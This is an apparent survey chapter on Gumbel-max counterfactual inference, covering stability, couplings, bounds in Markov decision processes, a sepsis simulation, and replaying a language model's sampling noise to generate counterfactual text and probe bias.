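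The Gumbel-max model satisfies the condition for any number of outcomes, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that outcome $i$ occurred and that, with the same noise, outcome $j$ would have occurred after the intervention. Since the largest sum wins each time,

$$\log p_i + U_i > \log p_j + U_j$$

$$\log p_i' + U_i < \log p_j' + U_j$$

Subtracting the first inequality from the second cancels the noise:

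$$\log p_i' - \log p_i < \log p_j' - \log p_j$$

and therefore

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_i} < \frac{p_j'}{p_j}$$

So $j$ can replace $i$ only if $j$ has the larger factor, as the condition requires. In a language model the softmax denominators also cancel, so one can compare changes in the logits directly. One token can replace another only if its logit rose by more or fell by less.

The proof works for noise with any distribution, as long as the noise is added to the log-probabilities and the intervention leaves it unchanged. Gumbel noise is still needed to get the probabilities right, because Yellott's theorem excludes all other independent and identically distributed noise.

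### What stability leaves open

In the four-outcome example, stability rules out outcomes 1 and 3, whose factors are smaller than outcome 2's. Outcome 2 could still remain or change to outcome 4, and the Gumbel-max model assigns a probability to each. Write $X_j = e^{-U_j}$, which follows an exponential distribution with rate 1. Outcome 2 wins under both actions if every other outcome satisfies

$$X_j > X_2 \max\!\left(\frac{p_j}{p_2},\, \frac{p_j'}{p_2'}\right)$$

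The maxima for outcomes 1, 3 and 4 are 1, 1.2 and 2, so the probability of winning both times is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1 + 1.2 + 2} = \frac{1}{5.2} \approx 0.19$$

Dividing by 0.25, the probability of observing outcome 2, gives about a 77% chance that the patient would still have ended up in state 2 and a 23% chance of state 4.

For these two actions, stability alone allows any chance from 0 to 100% that outcome 2 would have remained. The order 1, 2, 4, 3 satisfies it and changes outcome 2 to outcome 4 every time. A mechanism that always kept outcome 2, and gave outcome 4 its extra probability by converting every outcome 1 and one in six outcome 3s, would also satisfy it. The 77% comes from using the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced as a further assumption because stability gave them no formula for the counterfactual distribution.

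Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, also question whether stability captures enough of our intuitions. In their example, a process could have gone to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it went to state 1. From a different starting point, the probabilities would have been 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max model raises the counterfactual probability of state 2 from 60% to 65%, even though the process had a chance to go there and didn't. This happens because the observation gives states 0 and 2 the same handicap in the race, which delays state 0 more because it is slower. The shift is small, but Lally and colleagues argue that missing a chance to occur should never make a state more likely.

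### From single steps to whole episodes

To build a counterfactual trajectory, Oberst and Sontag first draw Gumbel noise for each recorded transition from its posterior given the state, the action and the next state, using either rejection sampling or the truncated Gumbel method. They then start again from the recorded initial state and let the new policy choose the actions. At each step, they combine that step's inferred noise with the transition probabilities for the counterfactual trajectory's current state and action to get the next state. The trajectory matches the record until the new policy chooses a different action, after which the states may differ too.

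The effect of the record can fade after that point. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that if the counterfactual and recorded states have no possible next state in common, the inferred noise makes no difference at that step. The recorded transition carries no information about the noise of states it could not have reached. The next state then has the same distribution as in a fresh simulation, even though the output still looks like a counterfactual. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so in text this complete loss of influence can occur only if the sampler discards some tokens, as top-$k$ sampling does.

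With a counterfactual for every episode, the average benefit of a new policy becomes a sum of individual benefits. Let $\tau$ be a recorded trajectory, $R$ its total reward and $\tau_{\text{new}}(u)$ the trajectory of the new policy under noise $u$. Among episodes that begin with the observation $o$, the expected gain is

$$\delta_o = \int p_{\text{obs}}(\tau \mid o)\; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim p(u \mid \tau)}\big[R(\tau_{\text{new}}(u)) - R(\tau)\big]\, d\tau$$

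This follows from the averaging result of Buesing and colleagues. The expectation in the middle is the estimated gain for one recorded episode, so a doctor can sort patients by this gain and read the records of those with the largest.

The total on the left is the same for every causal model that fits the probabilities, but different models can divide it differently among the episodes. For example, two policies might each save half the patients. In one causal model, both policies save the same patients, so nobody's outcome depends on the choice of policy and the list of patients to review is empty. In another, each policy saves exactly the patients whom the other loses, so the list includes everybody. The average difference between the policies is zero in both models.

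*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) later used the same Gumbel-max model in an algorithm that finds the policy that would have most improved an episode's expected outcome while changing at most $k$ of its actions. The paper applies the algorithm to records of cognitive behavioural therapy.

### The sepsis experiment

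Oberst and Sontag tried their method on a simulated hospital ward with 1,000 sepsis patients. Other researchers had recently proposed using reinforcement learning to choose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator tracked heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and the available treatments were antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. One patient in five had diabetes, which made glucose less stable. A patient died if three or more vital signs were out of range at once, and was discharged when all four vital signs were normal and all treatment had stopped. Discharge earned a reward of 1, death earned −1, and an episode that reached neither within 20 steps earned 0.

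A near-optimal policy represented the clinicians. It had full knowledge of the simulator and took a random alternative action 5% of the time. The researchers then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, estimated an MDP from the remaining data, and computed the best policy for that MDP. As they expected, this learned policy was worse than the clinicians' policy.

The standard checks failed to reveal this. In the main run, both weighted importance sampling and simulation in the learned MDP rated the learned policy above the clinicians'. Repeating the whole procedure 100 times gave these average rewards per patient:

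| | Glucose and diabetes hidden | All variables visible |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, observed | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Learned policy, importance sampling on the training episodes | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Learned policy, importance sampling on new episodes | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Learned policy, simulated in the learned MDP | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Learned policy, true result | −0.27 | −0.19 |

The importance sampling estimates varied widely between repetitions, from −0.92 to 0.99 on new episodes with the variables hidden. The simulated estimates were more consistent but much too high. They were also too high when the model had all the variables, so the missing glucose readings can't be the only cause. That model has 1,440 states instead of 144, so a thousand patients provide little data on each.

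The counterfactual method's average was just as over-optimistic because it used the same learned MDP, and good inference of the noise can't correct wrong transition probabilities. The learned rules were wrong in the sepsis experiment, whereas in Sokoban the true rules were given and only the distribution of levels was hard to model, which real episodes corrected.

The individual episodes were more useful. Oberst and Sontag drew five counterfactual trajectories for each patient and compared the most common counterfactual outcome with the real one. In about 10% of the episodes, the patient had died but the model predicted that the learned policy would have led to discharge. A doctor can check these surprising predictions against the patients' charts.

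They followed one of these patients in detail. The recorded and counterfactual trajectories were the same until the third time step, when the learned policy chose a different action. All five counterfactuals then ended in a quick discharge because the policy stopped treatment. But the patient's chart, unlike the model, included glucose, which was dangerously low at several later points. The learned MDP had picked up the rule that patients go home if their heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen are normal and treatment stops. This rule usually held because dangerous glucose levels were rare, but the MDP could not represent the exceptions.

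The counterfactuals helped to find the flaw because an expert could recognise that they were wrong. The reviewer needed information that the model lacked, so a hospital that had never measured glucose would have had nothing to compare with the prediction.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) addresses part of the problem by replacing each estimated transition probability with a confidence interval and computing the range of counterfactuals that remain possible. This would show more accurately how little can be learned from 1,000 patients. It would not have revealed the danger of low glucose, because the intervals surround probabilities that average over patients with and without diabetes.

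The experiment also provides no evidence that the Gumbel-max model gives the right counterfactuals. Oberst and Sontag didn't run a different mechanism on the same patients to see whether it flagged the same 10%, and they suggested studying how much the choice of mechanism matters. They knew of no other mechanism that satisfies counterfactual stability and can reproduce any discrete distribution, but hadn't proved that none exists. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-Max Causal Mechanisms*, which looks for other ways to choose a mechanism, objects that their justification depends on intuition.

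## Other mechanisms that fit the same probabilities, 2021 onwards

Mechanisms other than Gumbel-max also satisfy counterfactual stability, the condition that an outcome can change only to one whose probability grew by a larger factor. Oberst and Sontag had left open whether any did. Haugh and Singal (2022) settled the question in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* by computing the lowest and highest chance of survival that stable mechanisms allow for one patient. The two numbers differed, so more than one mechanism must be stable.

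The colour example shows how much mechanisms that satisfy stability can differ. Suppose steering the model swaps the probabilities of blue and purple, so the probabilities of blue, green and purple change from $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ to $q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$. This multiplies the probability of blue by 0.4, green by 1 and purple by 2.5.

Purple has the largest factor, so a run that named purple still names purple. Blue has the smallest, so no other colour can change to blue. The 20% of runs that name blue after steering must therefore all have named it before, so 40% of the runs that originally named blue still do. Stability does not determine what happens to green. Inverse transform sampling with the colours in the order blue, green, purple turns every green into purple, while the order blue, purple, green keeps every green. Both orders are stable for this pair of distributions. In a vocabulary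 of 100,000 tokens, stability generally fixes the retention probability, the chance that the observed token stays the same, only for the tokens with the largest and smallest factors.

Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other stable mechanisms exist and call Gumbel-max a natural first step. Gumbel-max is unique only within Thurstone's framework, which excludes inverse transform sampling.

### How often Gumbel-max keeps the observed token

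The exponential race gives the retention probability under Gumbel-max. Before the intervention, token $j$'s clock rings at rate $p_j$. Call the time of its ring $E_j$. The noise stays the same when the rates change to $q_j$, so the intervention only rescales each time, to $E_j\,p_j/q_j$. If token $i$ rang first before the intervention, it still rings first afterwards provided that every other token satisfies

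$$E_j > c_j E_i, \qquad c_j = \frac{q_j/p_j}{q_i/p_i}$$

Suppose that token $i$ rang at time $t$. The other clocks hadn't rung yet, and the remaining wait for each was a fresh exponential variable with rate $p_j$. A token with $c_j \le 1$ can't overtake. A token with $c_j > 1$ fails to overtake only if its remaining wait was longer than $(c_j - 1)t$, which has probability $\exp(-p_j(c_j-1)t)$. The waits are independent, so these probabilities multiply to $e^{-St}$, where

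$$S = \sum_{j \ne i} p_j \max(0,\, c_j - 1)$$

The rates $p_j$ add up to 1, so the first ring also has rate 1, and its time is independent of which clock rings. Averaging over $t$ gives

$$P(i \text{ is kept} \mid i \text{ was observed}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-t}\,e^{-St}\,dt = \frac{1}{1+S}$$

*Learning Generalized Gumbel-Max Causal Mechanisms* contains an equivalent formula for the probability that $i$ wins both times. Dividing that by $p_i$ gives $1/(1+S)$.

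If the model output blue, $c_j$ is 2.5 for green and 6.25 for purple. Then $S = 0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 5.25 = 1.5$, and blue remains the output 40% of the time, as stability requires. If it output green, only purple can replace it, so $S = 0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.3$ and green remains 77% of the time. If it output purple, $S = 0$ and purple always remains. Averaged using the original probabilities, the two runs produce the same color 63% of the time.

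Under Gumbel-max, 23% of the runs that produced green change to purple, although green's probability stays the same. They change because green's noisy logit still has to beat purple's, and purple's logit is now higher. In every 100 runs, about 7 change from green to purple and about 7 others change from blue to green, which keeps green's total at 30.

This holds more generally. If the observed token's probability doesn't change, $S$ equals the total variation distance

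$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j - q_j|$$

which is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others, here 0.3. The token then survives with probability $1/(1+\delta)$. An intervention that reshuffles nearly all the probability among the other tokens can therefore replace it almost half the time. When a word differs between a string and its counterfactual, one can't conclude that the intervention made the original word less likely.

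### The most agreement that is possible

Every noise mechanism implies a coupling of $p$ and $q$, a joint distribution of the two outcomes with marginals $p$ and $q$. A *maximal coupling* makes the outcomes agree as often as possible, with probability $\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i) = 1 - \delta$, which is 70% in the colour example.

*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) gives the standard method, which keeps the observed token $i$ with probability $\min(1, q_i/p_i)$. Otherwise, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose probabilities rose, in proportion to how much they rose. Here, an observed green never changes, and an observed blue either stays blue or becomes purple.

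| Mechanism | Blue kept | Green kept | Purple kept | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh independent draw | 20% | 30% | 50% | 29% |
| Inverse transform, order blue, green, purple | 40% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Gumbel-max | 40% | 77% | 100% | 63% |
| Maximal coupling | 40% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The maximal coupling is also stable, because it replaces only tokens whose probabilities fell, and only with tokens whose probabilities rose. However, it needs both distributions at once, whereas a structural equation must return a token given only one distribution and the noise. Apart from this limitation, it looks like the better choice for producing minimal pairs.

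*Learning Generalized Gumbel-Max Causal Mechanisms* proves that no structural equation can give a maximal coupling for every pair of distributions. Daliri and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a short argument that uses three outcomes and three distributions. Each distribution rules out a different outcome and gives the other two probability one half. Under a maximal coupling, samples from any two of these distributions would agree half the time. If one mechanism samples from all three with the same noise, the three results can't all be equal, because each outcome is impossible under one of the distributions. At most one of the three pairs can therefore agree on each draw, so at least one pair agrees no more than a third of the time. Under Gumbel-max, each pair agrees exactly a third of the time.

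For any two distributions, Daliri and colleagues prove that Gumbel-max agrees at least

$$\frac{1-\delta}{1+\delta}$$

of the time. No mechanism can guarantee more than this from $\delta$ alone, a result that Bavarian and colleagues first proved in 2020. The bound is never less than half of what the maximal coupling achieves. In the colour example it is 54%, so the actual 63% falls about midway between the guarantee and the maximum. With only two outcomes, Gumbel-max always reaches the maximum.

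Daliri and colleagues wanted these bounds for speculative decoding, which speeds up a large language model by having a small model draft several tokens. The large model checks them in parallel and keeps those that match its own draws. The usual method relies on a maximal coupling, so replacing the small model can change the large model's text, even with the same random seed. If both models use the same Gumbel noise, the text depends only on the large model and the seed.

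Weighted MinHash is another mechanism that works for every pair of distributions. It gives each of $n$ tokens a segment of length $p_j$ in its own unit of the interval from 0 to $n$, then draws random points from the interval until one lands in a segment, and chooses that segment's token. This mechanism isn't stable, because if the chosen token's segment shrinks and the deciding point now misses it, a later point may hit a token that shrank even more. Weighted MinHash never chooses the same token under both distributions more often than Gumbel-max does. For the distributions $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$ and $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$, it does so 58% of the time and Gumbel-max 67%, which is the maximum.

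Gumbel-max often came close to the maximal coupling on next-token distributions from Gemma models with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters. The theory doesn't explain why it does so much better than guaranteed, but Daliri and colleagues suspect that having most of the probability on a few tokens helps.

### Learning a mechanism

*Learning Generalized Gumbel-Max Causal Mechanisms* treats the choice of mechanism as an optimisation problem. The researchers choose a loss that scores each pair of observed and counterfactual outcomes, and a set of distribution pairs of interest. They then train a neural network to reduce the loss while reproducing every distribution exactly.

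Their main construction adds a hidden cluster $z$. The mechanism first draws a cluster without looking at the outcome probabilities $p$, and then uses the Gumbel-max trick to draw an outcome from a distribution $\pi(x \mid z, p)$ specific to that cluster. The cluster and the noise both stay the same under an intervention. The cluster distributions have to average out to the original one:

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\pi(x \mid z, p) = p(x)$$

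To ensure this, the network produces a table with a row for each cluster and a column for each outcome. An algorithm repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until their totals are nearly right, and a final accept-or-reject step on each draw removes the remaining error. To find the counterfactual of an observed outcome, one draws a cluster from the posterior given that outcome, then infers the Gumbel noise within that cluster in the usual way. With a single cluster, the mechanism reduces to ordinary Gumbel-max.

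The experiments used 20 equally likely clusters. In the colour example, that would be enough for a maximal coupling:

- Four clusters give blue both before and after steering.
- Six give blue before and purple after.
- Six give green both times.
- Four give purple both times.

The outcomes agree in 14 of the 20 clusters, or 70% of the time. This arrangement suits one particular pair of distributions. Trained on pairs close to a single target, the network learned a nearly maximal coupling. As the range of training pairs widened, its performance fell to that of Gumbel-max, as the impossibility result would suggest.

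They also trained it to reduce the variance of an estimated treatment effect. If $h$ is the reward for an outcome, every mechanism gives the same average of $h(x) - h(y)$, but this difference varies less when the two outcomes tend to earn similar rewards. In one test, outcomes with higher numbers were more probable under the first distribution and less probable under the second. The variances were:

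| Mechanism | Reward rises with the outcome's number | Reward follows no order |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 2.73 | 0.83 |
| Gumbel-max | 2.46 | 0.50 |
| Inverse transform | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Learned clusters | 2.00 | 0.21 |
| Best coupling for the pair | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Inverse transform sampling was optimal when the reward followed the order of the outcomes, and worse than independent draws when it didn't. The learned clusters clearly beat Gumbel-max only for the unordered reward, because the standard errors in the first column are as large as 0.4. The learned mechanisms again had lower variance than the fixed ones on single time steps from the sepsis simulator.

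Anyone who wants only the average effect can safely use whichever mechanism has the lowest variance. The choice is harder to defend for an individual case, because the trained mechanism depends on the reward. Two hospitals that scored the same outcomes differently would train different mechanisms, and could disagree about what would have happened to the same patient. The researchers acknowledge that no experiment could confirm or reject such a choice, and say that modellers are responsible for choosing suitable criteria.

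### Stable but implausible counterfactuals

Haugh and Singal also question whether stability is the right condition. In their example, a patient's outcome can be bad, better or best, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Suppose an untreated patient had the "better" outcome, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse off. Stability still allows this patient's outcome under treatment to be "bad", because the probability of "bad" stayed the same while that of "better" fell by a third.

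Under Gumbel-max, the retention formula gives a 67% probability that the patient would still have been "better". Patients whose outcome was "bad" would keep it 91% of the time, and stability rules out a change from "best" to "bad", so the rest of the treated probability of "bad" must come from patients who were "better". This gives a 6% chance that the treatment would have harmed the patient, and a 27% chance of "best".

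Inverse transform sampling, with the outcomes ordered from bad to best, gives "better" with probability two thirds, "best" with probability one third, and no harm. It works here because the outcomes have a natural order, which a vocabulary of tokens lacks. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) builds knowledge of such an order into a condition called counterfactual ordering, which is strictly stronger than stability.

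Haugh and Singal conclude that stability needs support from knowledge of the particular application. They prefer to compute the whole range of answers the known probabilities allow and narrow it only with assumptions an expert would accept.

Their main case is a woman whose insurer wrongly refused to pay for mammograms and who later died of breast cancer. A court wants to know the probability that she would have lived if the insurer had paid. The model has seven states, from healthy to dead, and moves in six-month steps. Her true states are hidden, so the researchers draw 100 possible histories that fit her records. They assume only that the joint distribution of what would happen under different conditions reproduces the known probabilities. An optimisation program searches for the joint distributions that give the lowest and highest chance of survival. Stability is easy to add because it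 sets some of the joint probabilities to zero. The assumption that better care never leads to a worse state is also easy to add.

The first of the two invented patients in this analysis had one negative test, received no further screening, and died without a diagnosis. With screening, her chance of survival would have been above 85% under every mechanism. Across mechanisms, that chance varied by about 10 percentage points with no added assumptions, about 5 with stability, and about 1 with the assumption that better care never does harm.

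The second patient's cancer was found shortly before her death, and she died despite treatment. The model puts the chance of dying at about 1% per step with treatment, compared with 15% for untreated invasive cancer, so her cancer was probably aggressive. Her lower bound was close to zero, and the range was wide until the researchers added one of the two assumptions. Simulating the model with screening, but without inferring anything from the records, gave both women a survival chance near 1.

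*A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) bounds how much of a casino's winnings came from secretly switching to a loaded die. A finite number of rolls leaves a range of possible answers, but the average becomes identifiable as the number of rolls goes to infinity.

### Bounds for Markov decision processes

Computing bounds over all mechanisms can take a great deal of computation. One general method lists every deterministic rule that assigns a next state to each combination of state and action, then searches over all the ways to spread probability among these rules. Even a process with three states and two actions has $3^6 = 729$ such rules. Lally and colleagues proved in 2025 that short formulas can replace this search in a fully observed Markov decision process. The bounds for each counterfactual transition depend only on its own probabilities and those of the recorded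 transition.

They assume stability and a second condition, *counterfactual monotonicity*. This condition formalizes their objection to Gumbel-max, that an outcome should never become more likely because it could have occurred and didn't. It also requires that observing an outcome not make it less likely in the counterfactual than it would otherwise be.

For a run that named green, stability alone allows any retention probability from 0 to 100%. The formulas of Lally and colleagues raise the lower bound to 50%, because purple can be no more likely than its ordinary 50% and stability excludes blue. The upper bound stays at 100% because the formulas impose the conditions only for the outcome that occurred. If the conditions had to hold whichever colour came up, the upper bound would fall to 83%, since always keeping green would turn blue into purple 60% of the time, above the 50% limit. The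 maximal coupling therefore violates monotonicity in this example, while Gumbel-max, at 77%, satisfies it.

Stability also did little to narrow the bounds in the tests on whole decision processes. In the more random of two grid-navigation tasks, the average width of the bounds on a transition probability was 0.646 with no assumptions, 0.638 with stability alone, and 0.552 with both conditions. In the sepsis simulator, the width was about 0.14 in all three cases.

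Lally and colleagues then looked for policies that do well under the worst mechanism within the bounds. These robust policies beat the policies based on Gumbel-max in all five test environments. In the sepsis simulator, their worst-case value averaged 1,660, compared with −85 for the Gumbel-max policies. This comparison favours the robust policies because they were designed to maximise worst-case value. When the team instead sampled mechanisms from within the bounds, the Gumbel-max policy sometimes had the higher average reward, including on a sepsis episode that had ended in catastrophe.

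In 2026, Lally and colleagues used their bounds for estimated transition probabilities to find the fewest actions that would have had to change to guarantee a given expected reward. One recorded path in the grid task ended in a fire. With one action changed, most counterfactual paths avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changed, over 60% reached it. Calculations that assumed Gumbel-max often gave too few changes, so the recommended changes might not have been enough if the true mechanism were different.

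## Recording and replaying a language model's sampling noise, 2024

A language model's sampler is software, so whoever runs the model can choose the sampling mechanism and record its random draws. A hospital, by contrast, can't look up which mechanism turned a treatment into an outcome. In September 2024, Chatzi and colleagues gave two existing models a Gumbel-max sampler, without retraining them, and recorded its noise so they could replay it after changing a word. The work appeared at the 2025 Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning.

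### The equations for a whole text

The exogenous variables are the prompt $S_q$ and the noise $U_1, \dots, U_K$, with one independent draw for each of at most $K$ steps. The rest of the causal model consists of four equations:

$$S_0 = S_q, \qquad D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}), \qquad T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i), \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} \circ T_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the text after step $i$, $f_D$ is the network, and $\circ$ appends the new token to the text. The text stops growing after the end token. Chatzi and colleagues chose the Gumbel-max trick for the sampler $f_T$, with the logarithms of the probabilities in $D_i$ as the logits.

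To generate a counterfactual, they replace the text up to step $i$ with an altered version $\tilde s$ and rebuild everything after it with the recorded noise values $u_j$:

$$S'_i = \tilde s, \qquad S'_j = S'_{j-1} \circ f_T\big(f_D(S'_{j-1}),\, u_j\big) \quad \text{for } j > i$$

Because the noise is known, there is nothing to infer, and the answer is a single string. (Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise from the text, which gives a distribution over strings.)

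The favourite colour example, with made-up numbers, shows how this could work. The response has reached "It is the color of the", and the next word depends on whether the colour was blue or purple.

| Next word | Noise | Probability after "blue" | Sum | Probability after "purple" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sea | 0.9 | 50% | 0.21 | 10% | −1.40 |
| sky | 0.1 | 40% | −0.82 | 20% | −1.51 |
| lavender | 0.5 | 10% | −1.80 | 70% | 0.14 |

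Each sum is the noise plus the logarithm of the probability. "Sea" has the largest sum in the original and "lavender" has the largest in the counterfactual. Earlier words, such as "It" and "is", have similar probabilities after either colour, so the same noise usually selects them again.

### Storing the generator's state

Recording the noise directly would take a lot of memory, because every step uses one value for each token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 500-token response uses 50 million values, or about 200 megabytes at four bytes each.

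Chatzi and colleagues avoid this by storing the state of the random number generator instead. A generator of this kind is a deterministic program, so restoring its earlier state makes it produce the same numbers again. In PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, they give the size of a state as 16 integers, which makes 8,000 integers for the whole response. The replay then goes as follows:

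1. Put the altered text in place of the original up to step $i$.
2. For the next step, restore the generator to the state it had at that step in the original run, and regenerate the Gumbel values.
3. Run the network on the new text, add the noise to the new log-probabilities, and append the token with the largest sum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end token or the maximum length.

Storing a state for every step also avoids the misalignment caused by reusing a seed, because the word after "purple" gets the same noise as the word after "blue" did. The altered text can be longer or shorter than the original because the replay resumes from the chosen step.

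The alignment can still fail later in the text. If the counterfactual text gains an extra token partway through, the model samples each later token with the noise originally used for the token after it. The noise then no longer favours the original wording, even where the two texts would otherwise continue in the same way.

The method requires control of the sampler when the text is generated. A user who has only the text, or who uses a commercial model through an interface that hides the sampler, has no states to restore. The interventions change only tokens in the prompt or response, not the network. In a later example of a prompt intervention, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) changes the score specified in the prompt, then replays the noise behind a piece of student writing.

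Beckers objects to any change of sampler, arguing that the method swaps in a convenient one and then treats the result as the same language model. This objection has less force for models that already use a Gumbel-max sampler. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), PyTorch's default sampler for categorical distributions implements the Gumbel-max model. For a program that uses this default, replay gives what the program itself would have produced from the same random numbers.

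### Top-k and top-p sampling

Many language models don't sample from the full distribution. Besides top-$k$ sampling, a common method is top-$p$ sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold $p$. The causal model can easily include either method by taking the largest sum among only the tokens kept, but Chatzi and colleagues point out that it may then violate counterfactual stability.

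Suppose the probabilities of blue, green and purple are 50%, 30% and 20%, the sampler keeps the top two, and the noise is 0 for blue, 1 for green and 3 for purple. Purple has the highest sum of log probability and noise, but the sampler has discarded it, so the output is green. An intervention then changes the probabilities to 10%, 60% and 30%. The top two are now green and purple, and the output is purple because its sum is 1.80 and green's is 0.49. The output has changed from green to purple even though green's probability doubled and purple's rose by only half.

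The noise on purple had no effect in the original run, but it decided the outcome once truncation no longer excluded purple. Stability still holds for the probabilities after truncation, because purple's rose from zero, which counts as an increase by an infinite factor. It is not guaranteed for the network's own probabilities, which are usually what a researcher wants to learn about.

### Captain Lyra and Captain Maeve

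The researchers asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct, an open model, for a fantasy story about a captain. In the original story, Captain Lyra has spent years looking for the Golden Isle, which grants a wish to whoever finds it. She reaches for a chest of gold, the island fades, and she realises that she has lost the love of her crew and her family. The researchers then changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again, at a temperature of 0.9.

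With fresh noise, the story changed from the second sentence onwards, and the island became the home of a goddess who grants eternal youth. With the original noise, the second sentence and the start of the third stayed the same. Then "Lyra finally spotted the island on the horizon" became "she finally spotted its shimmering shores", and from there the plot also changed. Maeve wishes for her lost love, a sailor called Eamon, who walks out of the mist, and the story ends with a kiss.

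Other small changes had effects of very different sizes:

- Without the word "trusty" in the description of the ship, the story stayed the same until its last few words, where the captain is "lost at sea" instead of haunted by what might have been.
- With a new name for the ship, the story stayed the same up to the treasure chest. Then a rival captain arrived and defeated Lyra.
- When the "endless sea" became the "endless blue", "she had" changed to "she'd" in the next sentence, but the original wording resumed straight afterwards and lasted for more than a sentence. The story later turned into another happy reunion.

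The brief recovery after "she'd" is consistent with how the replay aligns the noise. "She had" and "she'd" are probably two tokens each, so the later words kept their original noise.

Chatzi and colleagues conclude that the model's probabilities are sensitive even to minor changes. The stories support this, because the text could not have changed if the probabilities and noise had stayed the same. But the size of a change in the plot is a poor guide to the size of the change in the probabilities. Suppose an irrelevant edit moves 1% of the probability at each step and leaves the probability of the original token alone. By the retention formula, each token is then kept with probability $1/1.01$, and a 150-token story stays entirely unchanged only about 22% of the time. A single early replacement also changes the context for every later token.

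For the same reason, the example doesn't show that the name Maeve makes happy endings more likely. Under different noise, the same change of name might turn a happy story into a sad one. Finding out which is more common would require many stories.

### How close the replayed text stays

A larger test used 2,000 questions from LMSYS Chat 1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers asked Llama and Ministral-8B-Instruct, a Mistral model of the same size, to answer them briefly. They then replaced one randomly chosen token in the first half of each reply and, in a separate test, one in the second half. They drew each replacement from the model's own distribution, with the original token excluded and top-$p$ set to 0.9, so it was usually a plausible choice for the model.

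Each model then finished the 4,000 altered replies twice, once with fresh noise and once with the original noise. The researchers compared each new ending with the original one by normalised edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, divided by length.

Endings generated with replayed noise were closer to the originals than those generated with fresh noise, for both models and across the range of temperatures tested. This was also true with top-$k$ and top-$p$ sampling, even though these methods lose the guarantee of stability. Llama's endings were closer to the originals than Ministral's, whether the noise was fresh or replayed.

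Some advantage was to be expected because, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes, Gumbel-max counterfactuals always make the observed token more likely, and an unchanged token also preserves the context for the next one. The test shows that this advantage lasts for more than a few words, but there is no independent record of what the model would have written, so the test can't establish that the replayed ending is correct.

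### Inverse transform sampling on text

The researchers also tried inverse transform sampling on Llama as an alternative mechanism, keeping the vocabulary in a fixed order. It uses only one uniform random number per step, but it doesn't guarantee stability.

Replaying these uniform numbers also kept the endings closer to the originals than fresh sampling did, but the edit distances were higher than with Gumbel-max.

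This may be because inverse transform sampling places tokens in order along an interval, so changing some tokens' probabilities can move others. If 2% of the probability moves from late tokens to early ones, every token in between shifts by 0.02. An observed token in between whose probability stays at 2% then has no overlap with its old position, so the replay never keeps it, whereas Gumbel-max would keep it 98% of the time. Either mechanism would usually keep a token with a probability of 90%, which probably explains why inverse transform sampling still beats fresh noise.

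This was a first measurement on text of how much the choice of mechanism matters, which Oberst and Sontag had suggested studying. It covers only similarity to the original, and Gumbel-max scores highest on that measure partly because stability favours the original token. Preferring Gumbel-max for this reason assumes that closer counterfactuals are better.

Beckers argues that staying close to the original output is the wrong aim for some purposes. For example, the goal of a counterfactual explanation is to find a small change to the prompt that makes a large difference to the output, and a method biased toward the original output makes such changes harder to find. For cases where closeness is useful, he proposes sampling from the new distribution after removing the tokens that the stability condition rules out, which requires no stored noise.

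This rule is simple and works with any sampler, but it can fail to reproduce the steered model's probabilities. In the colour example from the previous section, steering changes the probabilities of blue, green and purple from 50%, 30% and 20% to 20%, 30% and 50%. If the original run produced blue, stability allows a change to any colour, so blue stays with its new probability of 20%. No other colour can change to blue. Over many runs, blue therefore comes up only 10% of the time, half as often as in the steered model. Replayed noise, by contrast, always reproduces the steered model's probabilities on average, whichever mechanism turns it into tokens.

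### Fictional people with a different sex or race

Chatzi and colleagues also used replay to look for bias. They asked each model three times for census data on 50 fictional people. Llama produced 127 people in total and Ministral 158, neither matching the number requested. The researchers dropped 13 of Llama's people who had an income of zero, leaving 114. Each entry gave the person's age and sex first, then citizenship, race and ethnicity, then family details and occupation, and finally income and education.

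The researchers then changed a person's sex or race and regenerated the rest of the entry with the original noise, at a temperature of 0.8. For sex and income they measured two effects:

- The *total effect* lets everything after sex change. A man who becomes a woman may also get a different occupation, and the new occupation may bring a different income.
- The *direct effect* keeps all the original attributes between sex and income, including occupation, and regenerates only from income onwards.

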